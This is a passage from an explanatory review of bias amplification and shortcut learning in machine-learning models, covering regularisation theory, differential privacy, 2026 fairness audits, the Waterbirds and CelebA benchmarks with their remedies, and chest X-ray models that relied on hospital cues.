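Here λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty, which works like weight decay. To represent model size, the researchers combine the features into random mixtures and have the regression learn one weight for each, so more mixtures mean more parameters. The result resembles a very simplified neural network. The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow very large in fixed proportions.

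An approximation accounts for training time by treating a short training run like a strong regularisation penalty. The table shows the predictions for two groups of equal size when there are three features for every four examples.

| Size of the shared model | Strong penalty or short training | Weak penalty or long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters than examples | Ratio about 1 | Below 1 |
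| About as many parameters as examples | Ratio about 1 | First below 1, then above 1 |
| More parameters than examples | Ratio about 1 | Above 1 |

In the left-hand column, a very strong penalty pushes every weight towards zero, so the shared and separate models make nearly the same useless predictions and have the same gap. As the penalty weakens, the models start to learn, and their size begins to affect the gap. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that large models may learn shortcuts that work better for one group than the other.

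The effect of adding parameters also depends on the number of features. If there are more features than examples, the ratio peaks when the model has as many parameters as examples, and it stays above 1 for larger models. If there are about as many features as examples, the ratio rises as the model grows and levels off far above 1. When the researchers added extraneous features, part of the gap in errors sometimes remained no matter how large the model was.

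In simulations, the measured gaps closely matched the formulas, although some of the larger values varied a lot between runs. The researchers also tested a more realistic neural network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. The two colours served as the groups, and the network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. The theory predicts a ratio below 1 here, because a shared model can learn from the cleaner red labels and use what it learns on green digits. As predicted, the gap was small for the shared model and much larger for the separate models. This result is encouraging for a theory of such simple models, but it confirms a prediction of dampening, not amplification.

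The theory predicts almost no amplification early in training, which seems to contradict the early surge that Hall and colleagues found. Much of this discrepancy comes from their different measures of amplification. A network that has learned only to spot inversion strongly exaggerates the link between group and class, whereas a heavily penalised regression has hardly learned anything. The theory therefore doesn't explain the surge but isn't refuted by it either.

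### Compression and privacy

Developers often compress a trained model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. One method, pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues found that compression barely changed image classifiers' overall accuracy but caused disproportionately high errors on a small subset of pictures. Errors rose most for under-represented features.

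Differentially private training limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the finished model. In ordinary training, each example pulls the model's weights in the direction that reduces the model's error on that example. The private version shrinks, or "clips", any pull above a fixed limit down to that limit, then adds random noise to the total.

Suppose 90% of the examples come from group A and have a pull of 0.5 each, while 10% come from group B and have a pull of 4 each, because the model still gets them badly wrong. Group A contributes 0.45 to the average pull and group B contributes 0.40. Limiting each example's pull to 1 leaves group A's contribution at 0.45 but cuts group B's to 0.10, so the noise is more likely to obscure it. Developers can't exempt group B from the limit, because the privacy guarantee depends on applying it to every example.

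In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and that differentially private training widened the gap. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Stinson (2022) describes a similar problem when organisations use differential privacy to anonymise data. People with disabilities may have such unusual records that they remain easy to identify, or the method may blur the records so much that the data no longer represents them.

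### Is algorithmic bias only a data problem?

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared the output of a tool for sharpening blurry pictures, which had turned a recognisable photo of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Stinson describes this as a popular view among AI researchers. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

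1. An algorithm is mathematics, and mathematics does not favour any group.
2. A trained model reproduces the patterns in its data, so different data would give it different biases.
3. Any bias in the output must therefore come from the data, and the right remedy is better data.

The claim about mathematics is true of a formula on its own, but an algorithm is a set of rules for a particular task. Stinson gives the example of alphabetical order, which is harmless for ordering queues at a conference. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes before they had hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data would not have prevented the delay.

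LeCun's example changes the data and keeps the system the same, so it shows that data matters but doesn't rule out an effect of design. Hall and colleagues kept the data the same and found that amplification changed with weight decay. Stinson gives another example from work by Ghadiri and colleagues on k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by keeping each point close to a cluster's centre. If the data contains a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one, k-means with two centres can place both inside the large group. When Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective, each group got its own centre.

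The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the conclusion about remedies. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), she argues that some design choices are better than others, and that changing them can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. As the ethics paper *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, developers who want to correct the data must know in advance which sensitive attributes are linked to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Even then, a model may infer group membership from other features. Hooker names training length and the use of differential privacy as design choices that can affect accuracy for under-represented groups.

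A defender of the data view could accept all of this and reasonably argue that a flaw in the data is still the cause, while design determines how much harm it does. Weight decay changed how much Hall's models amplified a bias, but the bias was already in the data. More examples from the small group might also have prevented the problem with k-means.

This is a fair point about where many disparities begin, but it doesn't show that better data is the only remedy, or even the cheapest. It also applies poorly to cases like the Toronto one, where the data is uneven because people themselves vary. Part of the disagreement is about blame, and Stinson recommends separating who is responsible for a bias from where in the system it arises.

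*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses an economic model in which biased decisions produce the training data but the resulting algorithm does not inherit the bias. If managers discriminate against African-American applicants and hire only the very best of them, employee records will show African-American staff performing unusually well. An algorithm trained to predict performance from these records would hire more African-American applicants than one trained on the records of unbiased managers. This result depends on how the managers' prejudice enters the data, since an algorithm can learn prejudice directly from prejudiced ratings, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

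For generative models, nobody yet knows what "better data" would be. In *Don't Just "Fix It in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training data is not enough, and no current training method reliably produces that result. Language models are trained in several stages, each of which might amplify, preserve or dampen a bias. Biderman and colleagues say researchers have not yet traced these effects through the whole process.

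### Measurements from 2026

Three recent studies try to measure how much bias models add in schools, hospitals and criminal justice. *BRIDGE the Gap* gives the clearest result. It trained a language model on human scores for short written answers to five questions on California's science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. For all five, the gap in top marks between English learners and other students was wider in the model's scores than in the human ones, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores.

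The human scores are the baseline, so the result separates what the model added from what it inherited. It doesn't show which design choice was responsible, because the study used only one type of model. The researchers trained on only 1% of the available answers to imitate questions with few responses, so a model trained on all the answers might behave differently.

The same study found that changing the data can reduce a bias that the model adds. The researchers used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rewrite other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners. Adding 20 of these rewritten answers to the training data for one question cut the amplification from 1.35 percentage points to 0.50, with almost no change in accuracy. On another question, amplification rose from 1.56 points to 1.70.

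Conclusions are harder to draw from *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, in which Soetan (2026) studied a language model trained on hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, varied the patient's race and gender, and recorded the probability the model gave to words such as "refused" and "requested" in a blank. Soetan counted 32 statistically significant differences from the results for white men, 21 of which were in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "requested" was almost twice as common in notes about Black patients as in those about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability when the patient was Black.

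Soetan concludes that the model itself generated most of the bias. The results suggest that it did more than copy word frequencies, but they don't isolate its contribution. ClinicalBERT started as BERT, a general language model, and the associations may come from the text BERT was trained on. The comparison also ignores the size of each difference. "Agitated" appeared 4.62 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.38 times for white patients, so a reversal there means little. Reversing an association is also different from amplifying it. The detailed tables list only 17 significant results, not 32.

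The largest reported effect is in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), who used data on people whom COMPAS had scored for risk. In the original data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be scored as high risk, defined as 6 or more out of 10. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions, on these data. It predicted that Black people were 2.66 times as likely as others to be high risk.

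This test compares a model directly with its training labels, but COMPAS produced those labels. It therefore shows what happened when a second model learned to imitate COMPAS, not how much bias COMPAS added to records of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias in its own data by at least as much, but their test cannot establish this. Wang and Russakovsky had compared COMPAS predictions with the recorded outcomes and found almost no amplification.

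The increase may also come largely from using a cut-off to turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If a logistic regression includes race as a feature and has no penalty on its weights, its average probability for each racial group equals that group's actual high-risk rate in the training data. Any extra disparity on those data would come from the cut-off, as it did for the lender. Reporting the probabilities alongside the final labels, as Jia and colleagues did for imSitu, would show how much of the increase the cut-off caused.

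## Hair-colour and bird classifiers that learned the wrong feature

Hall and colleagues gave networks an artificial shortcut by inverting pictures. Two widely used tests, CelebA and Waterbirds, contain shortcuts that could occur in real photographs. The shortcut is a person's gender in CelebA and the background behind the bird in Waterbirds, and each is spuriously correlated with the right answer. Networks given standard training can classify about 95% of the pictures correctly overall but only 41% of those in the rarest group.

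### Four groups in each test

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up both tests in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained networks on CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity faces, to classify each person's hair as blond or not. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water and trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each type of bird appears on the matching background.

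Combining the right answer with the spurious feature gives four groups in each test.

| CelebA group | Training pictures | Waterbirds group | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | Waterbirds on land | 56 |

Average accuracy barely reflects performance on small groups. A hair classifier that was right about every woman and labelled every man "not blond" would be 99.1% accurate on the CelebA training pictures despite misclassifying every blond man. A bird classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on Waterbirds, but wrong about every bird on the "wrong" background. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-group error.

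With standard training, the networks' average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but their worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. On the training pictures, they were at least 99.9% accurate even in the worst group, so they had fitted the rare examples without learning to classify new ones reliably.

### Larger models did worse on the rarest group

An obvious remedy is to give small groups more weight in training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this works much worse for overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example. To vary model size, they changed the width of a neural network for CelebA. For Waterbirds, they used a fixed network to extract features from each picture, combined these into between 1 and 10,000 random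 mixtures, and trained a logistic regression on the mixtures.

| With reweighted training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, worst-group error in training | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Best small model, worst-group error in testing | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Large models, worst-group error in training | 0% | 0% |
| Large models, worst-group error in testing | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |

The best small model for CelebA was the smallest one tested. Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who checked only the average would have picked a large model.

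Without reweighting, worst-group error was high whatever the size of the model. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this case in more detail in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* and found that larger models did no harm. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network pretrained on other images had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one, but size made little difference on CelebA. These results are compatible with the 2020 experiments, where the harm came from combining large models with reweighting. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models for developers who don't know which group each example belongs to.

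Larger models may not narrow the accuracy gap between groups. In MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy on this test, but the difference between the two did not change.

### Memorising the exceptions

Reweighting gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight. A small model that used only the background would get both groups of exceptions wrong, or half of the weighted total, so it has to learn something about the birds. A large model can use the background and memorise the exceptions from incidental details of each picture. Its training error is then zero, so giving the exceptions more weight makes no difference. Memorising the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set does not help the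 model classify new ones.

A large model could also fit the data by learning to recognise birds and memorising the pictures in which the bird is hard to make out. Sagawa and colleagues suggested in 2020 that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation. Suppose a model can always recognise the background but can't identify the bird in 10% of pictures. To fit all 4,795 Waterbirds pictures, it would have to memorise about 480 if it relied on the bird, but only the 240 in which the background doesn't match the bird if it relied on the background.

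This explanation implies that large models do worse only when pictures that fit the pattern greatly outnumber the exceptions and the spurious feature is more informative than the core feature. If half of the birds were on the wrong background, a model that relied on the background would have to memorise about 2,400 pictures. If a model could identify 99% of the birds from the birds themselves, it would have to memorise only about 48.

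The researchers tested both conditions on 3,000 artificial examples. Each had 100 core numbers, which averaged +1 or −1 depending on the right answer, and 100 spurious numbers, which averaged +1 or −1 depending on a spurious attribute. The attribute matched the right answer in 90% of examples. The researchers added random noise to all the numbers and measured how informative the spurious ones were by:

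information ratio = (variance of the noise in the core numbers) ÷ (variance of the noise in the spurious numbers)

At a ratio of 100, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the attribute matched the right answer only half of the time, large models did better than small ones. Small models also lost their advantage when the ratio was below about 1, or when the signal was removed from the spurious numbers. This last result is good evidence that the large models had been relying on those numbers.

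The researchers also proved a version of the result for a simple linear model. Among all the models that fit the training data perfectly, training converges on the one with the smallest weights, and memorising an example requires extra weight. For some constants a, b and c:

squared size of the weights, using the spurious feature ≤ a + b × (number of exceptions)

squared size of the weights, using the core feature ≥ c × (number of training examples)

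If exceptions are rare enough, using the spurious feature takes smaller weights. Under the theorem, a sufficiently large model then has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while a small model can have one below a quarter. However, the theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. It therefore proves that the mechanism is possible, but not that it caused the results on photographs.

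### Simplicity bias

In the artificial data, the core and spurious features were equally easy to learn. In other data, one is often much easier, and standard training tends to produce models that use the simplest feature available. This tendency is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes, so a feature that separates them with one straight line is simpler than one that needs a zigzag.

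In one experiment, researchers put a handwritten 0 above each picture of a car and a handwritten 1 above each picture of a truck. Either half of the image was enough to identify the class. When they shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled the vehicles, the networks' output hardly changed. On other artificial data, networks relied only on the simplest feature even when more complex ones were better predictors. Combining several networks did not solve the problem.

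Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replied that a network may learn the core feature even if it barely uses it. They trained networks on similar stacked images in which the top digit always matched the class, and worst-group accuracy on mismatched test images was 0%. They then used balanced data to train a logistic regression on the networks' internal features. The regression could accurately identify the bottom picture if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, it worked well only if the networks' original training data had included some images whose top digit didn't match the class.

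They found the same on Waterbirds. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a network that had seen no exceptions in training, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Pretraining on other photographs may have helped by teaching them about animals.

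*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can also cause disparities without a shortcut, even with balanced data, if one group's examples are harder for the model to learn than another's.

### Four remedies

Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The developer has to know the group of every training picture, but the method adds almost no computation. Reweighting can work even for large networks if the developer also uses strong regularisation or stops training early, so that the network cannot memorise all the training examples. In 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, though, it reduced worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 64.8%.

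Subsampling requires the same group labels, but deletes pictures at random from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This leaves 224 pictures in Waterbirds and about 5,500 in CelebA, less than 5% of each dataset. It works because relying on the shortcut now requires more memorisation than relying on the intended feature. In the earlier example, a model that relied on the background would now have to memorise 112 pictures, while one that relied on the bird would have to memorise only about 22.

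With subsampling, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. In the 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues, a large CelebA network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network with reweighting, though their average errors were almost equal. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it was seven times faster than group distributionally robust optimisation, a more elaborate method. Across four tests, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with subsampling and 80.5% with the slower method.

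Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective from the average loss to the loss in whichever group currently has the highest. It also needs a group label for every training example. The procedure is:

1. Give each group a starting weight.
2. Take an example from one group and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Raise that group's weight, by more if the loss is high, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
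4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a larger adjustment if its group has a high weight.
5. Repeat with another example.

Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of passes through the data. But it has the same weakness as reweighting, because a network that has memorised every example has almost no loss in any group. With ordinary regularisation, group DRO's accuracy in CelebA's worst group was 41.1%, the same as standard training's. When the researchers made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger, group DRO rose to 86.7% and standard training fell to 37.8%. The stronger penalty stopped both networks from fitting every example, and standard training then kept average accuracy high at the expense of the rare group.

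A model's performance is also more likely to drop between training and testing for small groups. The researchers allowed for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining, which reuses what a network has already learned. Most of the network turns a picture into a list of features, and the last layer gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features. The developer trains the whole network in the standard way, then replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group. Only this small set needs group labels. Retraining the layer is a logistic regression, which takes minutes on one graphics processor even with more than a million pictures.

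The table compares the methods on the same type of network. The figures for subsampling come from Idrissi and colleagues, those for last-layer retraining from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the rest from the 2019 study by Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Training examples that need group labels | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.7% | 47.8% |
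| Reweighting | All | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Subsampling | All | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | All | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The remedies usually cost some average accuracy. Group DRO lowered it from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

Differences of a few points between the remedies mean little, because the studies tuned their networks differently. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. With this search, even standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. When they chose settings by average accuracy, the methods' worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points across the four tests. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training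 it, and a method that trains without them may still need them for validation.

Last-layer retraining also depends on the core feature still being present in the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important information in earlier layers. They retrained a classifier on features selected from every layer and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

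### Newer vision-language models

The experiments above trained or adapted a network for a single task. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of pictures paired with text. Some can classify hair colour without further training, by checking whether a picture is closer to "a photo of a person with blonde hair" or to a description of another colour.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 openly available models this way. The best, which had not been trained for the task, had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. Picking the best of 194 models by test score tends to overstate performance, but the 11 models in its family, SigLIP, averaged 87.0%. The older and more varied CLIP family averaged 71.0%. Failure on CelebA is therefore no longer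 typical of the best models, but it still occurs.

The models were less reliable on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as pickups. The images contain two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow, and either may point to the wrong answer. Three models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

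Larger models were not consistently better. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25, but on CelebA in only 10 and on UrbanCars in 12. On average, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. Size was more closely associated with accuracy when the background and object both matched the car than when both conflicted with it, which suggests that part of larger models' advantage comes from using context better.

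Models trained on more data tended to do better on both tests. The effect of data quality is less clear. On UrbanCars, models trained on a curated collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but models trained on another curated collection of two billion pictures averaged only 62.8%, and filtered and unfiltered collections of about a billion pictures both gave 62.0%. On CelebA, however, the filtered collection of about a billion gave 81.1% and the unfiltered one 52.7%.

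These models have at most 3.6 billion parameters. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, including larger commercial ones. They began with about 56,000 questions from existing tests and collected the 11,225 that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and human reviewers then searched these for errors caused by a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene seem rainy. For each candidate, the researchers generated pictures with and without the feature. They kept 124 cases in which the feature cut at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

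All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original 124 pictures, but the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models may make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o3 was right on 50.0% of those with a misleading feature, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions. The study shows that large models of that period took shortcuts, but not that they did so often. Reviewers confirmed only 194 such errors among the original questions, though the search could have missed many because GPT-4o did the first round of checking.

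Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the 124 pictures from 16% to 42%. Further training on generated pictures with misleading features worked better, improving a small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2% to 78.4% on shortcuts it had not seen. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, probably because context is usually a helpful clue.

### Do the tests represent real tasks?

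Researchers still use both of the original tests. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) each evaluate a new method on them. In the second paper, group DRO scores 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, almost the same as in 2019.

Yang and colleagues call the two tests contrived because the correlations in them come from unrepresentative training data for one narrow task. The problem the tests imitate also occurs in practice. Some chest X-ray models, for example, relied on marks specific to a hospital. It is less clear whether a remedy that works on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds will work elsewhere.

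In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published scores for 22 methods on several tests and found reasons to doubt these benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image test, and even the rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly similar.

Bell and colleagues argue that a useful test should make standard training fail for some groups, give different methods different scores, and agree with similar tests. To judge similarity, they estimated how much of a test's difficulty comes from its spurious correlation by comparing how well a reweighted model and a standard one predict the worst group. Waterbirds and CelebA met all three requirements. They nevertheless oppose using CelebA because its labels assign people one of two genders based on an outside annotator's judgement,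 which could harm people who are non-binary or gender nonconforming.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose the remedy that performs best on the test most similar to their own data. In six of eight trials, this gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing the remedy with the best average across all tests. The gain was small on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region. Worst-group accuracy there was 59.25%, compared with 58.65% for the remedy with the best average. Spurious correlations contributed little to the difficulty of Dollar Street, so they question whether remedies designed for such correlations would do much to reduce image models' bias towards Western countries.

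## Chest X-ray models that used hospital and patient identity

Real chest X-rays contain shortcuts like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Hospitals use different scanners, and their technicians use different styles of metal token to mark left and right. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, these details become spuriously correlated with the disease.

Hospitals also serve different populations. In the chest X-ray collections used in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), 47% of the patients from Emory University were Black, compared with 5% of those from Stanford. A model whose predictions depend partly on a patient's hospital may therefore treat racial groups differently, even if it has no information about anyone's race.

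Most of the studies below measure performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

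| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as showing pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Testing a model on data from hospitals outside its training set is called external validation.

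The first figure was high largely because the two training hospitals had such different pneumonia rates. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. If you pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

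Within each hospital, where this rule can't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as among Mount Sinai patients, and the combined test had exaggerated how well it could detect pneumonia. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

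A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens were a strong clue, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify the hospital without them. Training at a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from inpatient ones every time, partly because the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia rates were 33% for emergency patients and 41% for inpatients.

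None of this proves that the pneumonia network used hospital identity. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that each had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
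| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the two training hospitals, but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. A patient with pneumonia may therefore get a lower score at a hospital where pneumonia is rare than one with equally diseased lungs at a hospital where it is common.

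### COVID-19 models that relied on markers and posture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, so researchers often took all their positive examples from one source and all their negative examples from another. A model could then tell positive from negative examples by any consistent difference between the sources.

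DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites with the 112,120 NIH X-rays. In the second, both the COVID-19 and the negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain, although the negative ones came from a single hospital and an earlier period. When networks trained on one dataset were tested on the other, AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and about 60% in the second.

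The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks had just as large a drop, so model size did not explain it. The first dataset might also have been easier because its images came from scientific papers, which may show unusually clear cases. But the drop remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

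Maps of the pixels that most affected the network's output sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image, it fell only from almost 100% to about 99%. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%.

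External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so a COVID-19 model could rely on either one and still pass external validation. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube might do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

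The COVID-19 models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### Removing hospital shortcuts

Reweighting and group DRO cannot help when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Training a network to ignore the source also fails, because the data provides no way to distinguish source from disease. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

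Milder shortcuts are easier to remove. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a model that was trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back, and that did better than a standard model at an outside hospital. Haynes found that COVID-19 models also generalized better to new datasets if developers first trained them on other chest X-rays instead of everyday photographs.

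Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether a network can separate positive from negative images using only one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. The network could do this with either property in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test can only find shortcuts its designers think of. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a set of tools from 2025 that summarises large collections and picks out images for people to check. The paper warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning.

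### Inferring race from X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues found that neural networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The researchers used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a genetic category. AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99 on three large chest X-ray collections, and at least 0.95 when they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. It was 0.81 for mammograms and as high as 0.96 for chest CT scans.

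The researchers could not find out which features the networks used. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size gave only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include much of the bone, left AUC at about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group had an AUC of only 0.75, which could mean that disease provides part of the signal or that the balanced data was harder to learn from.

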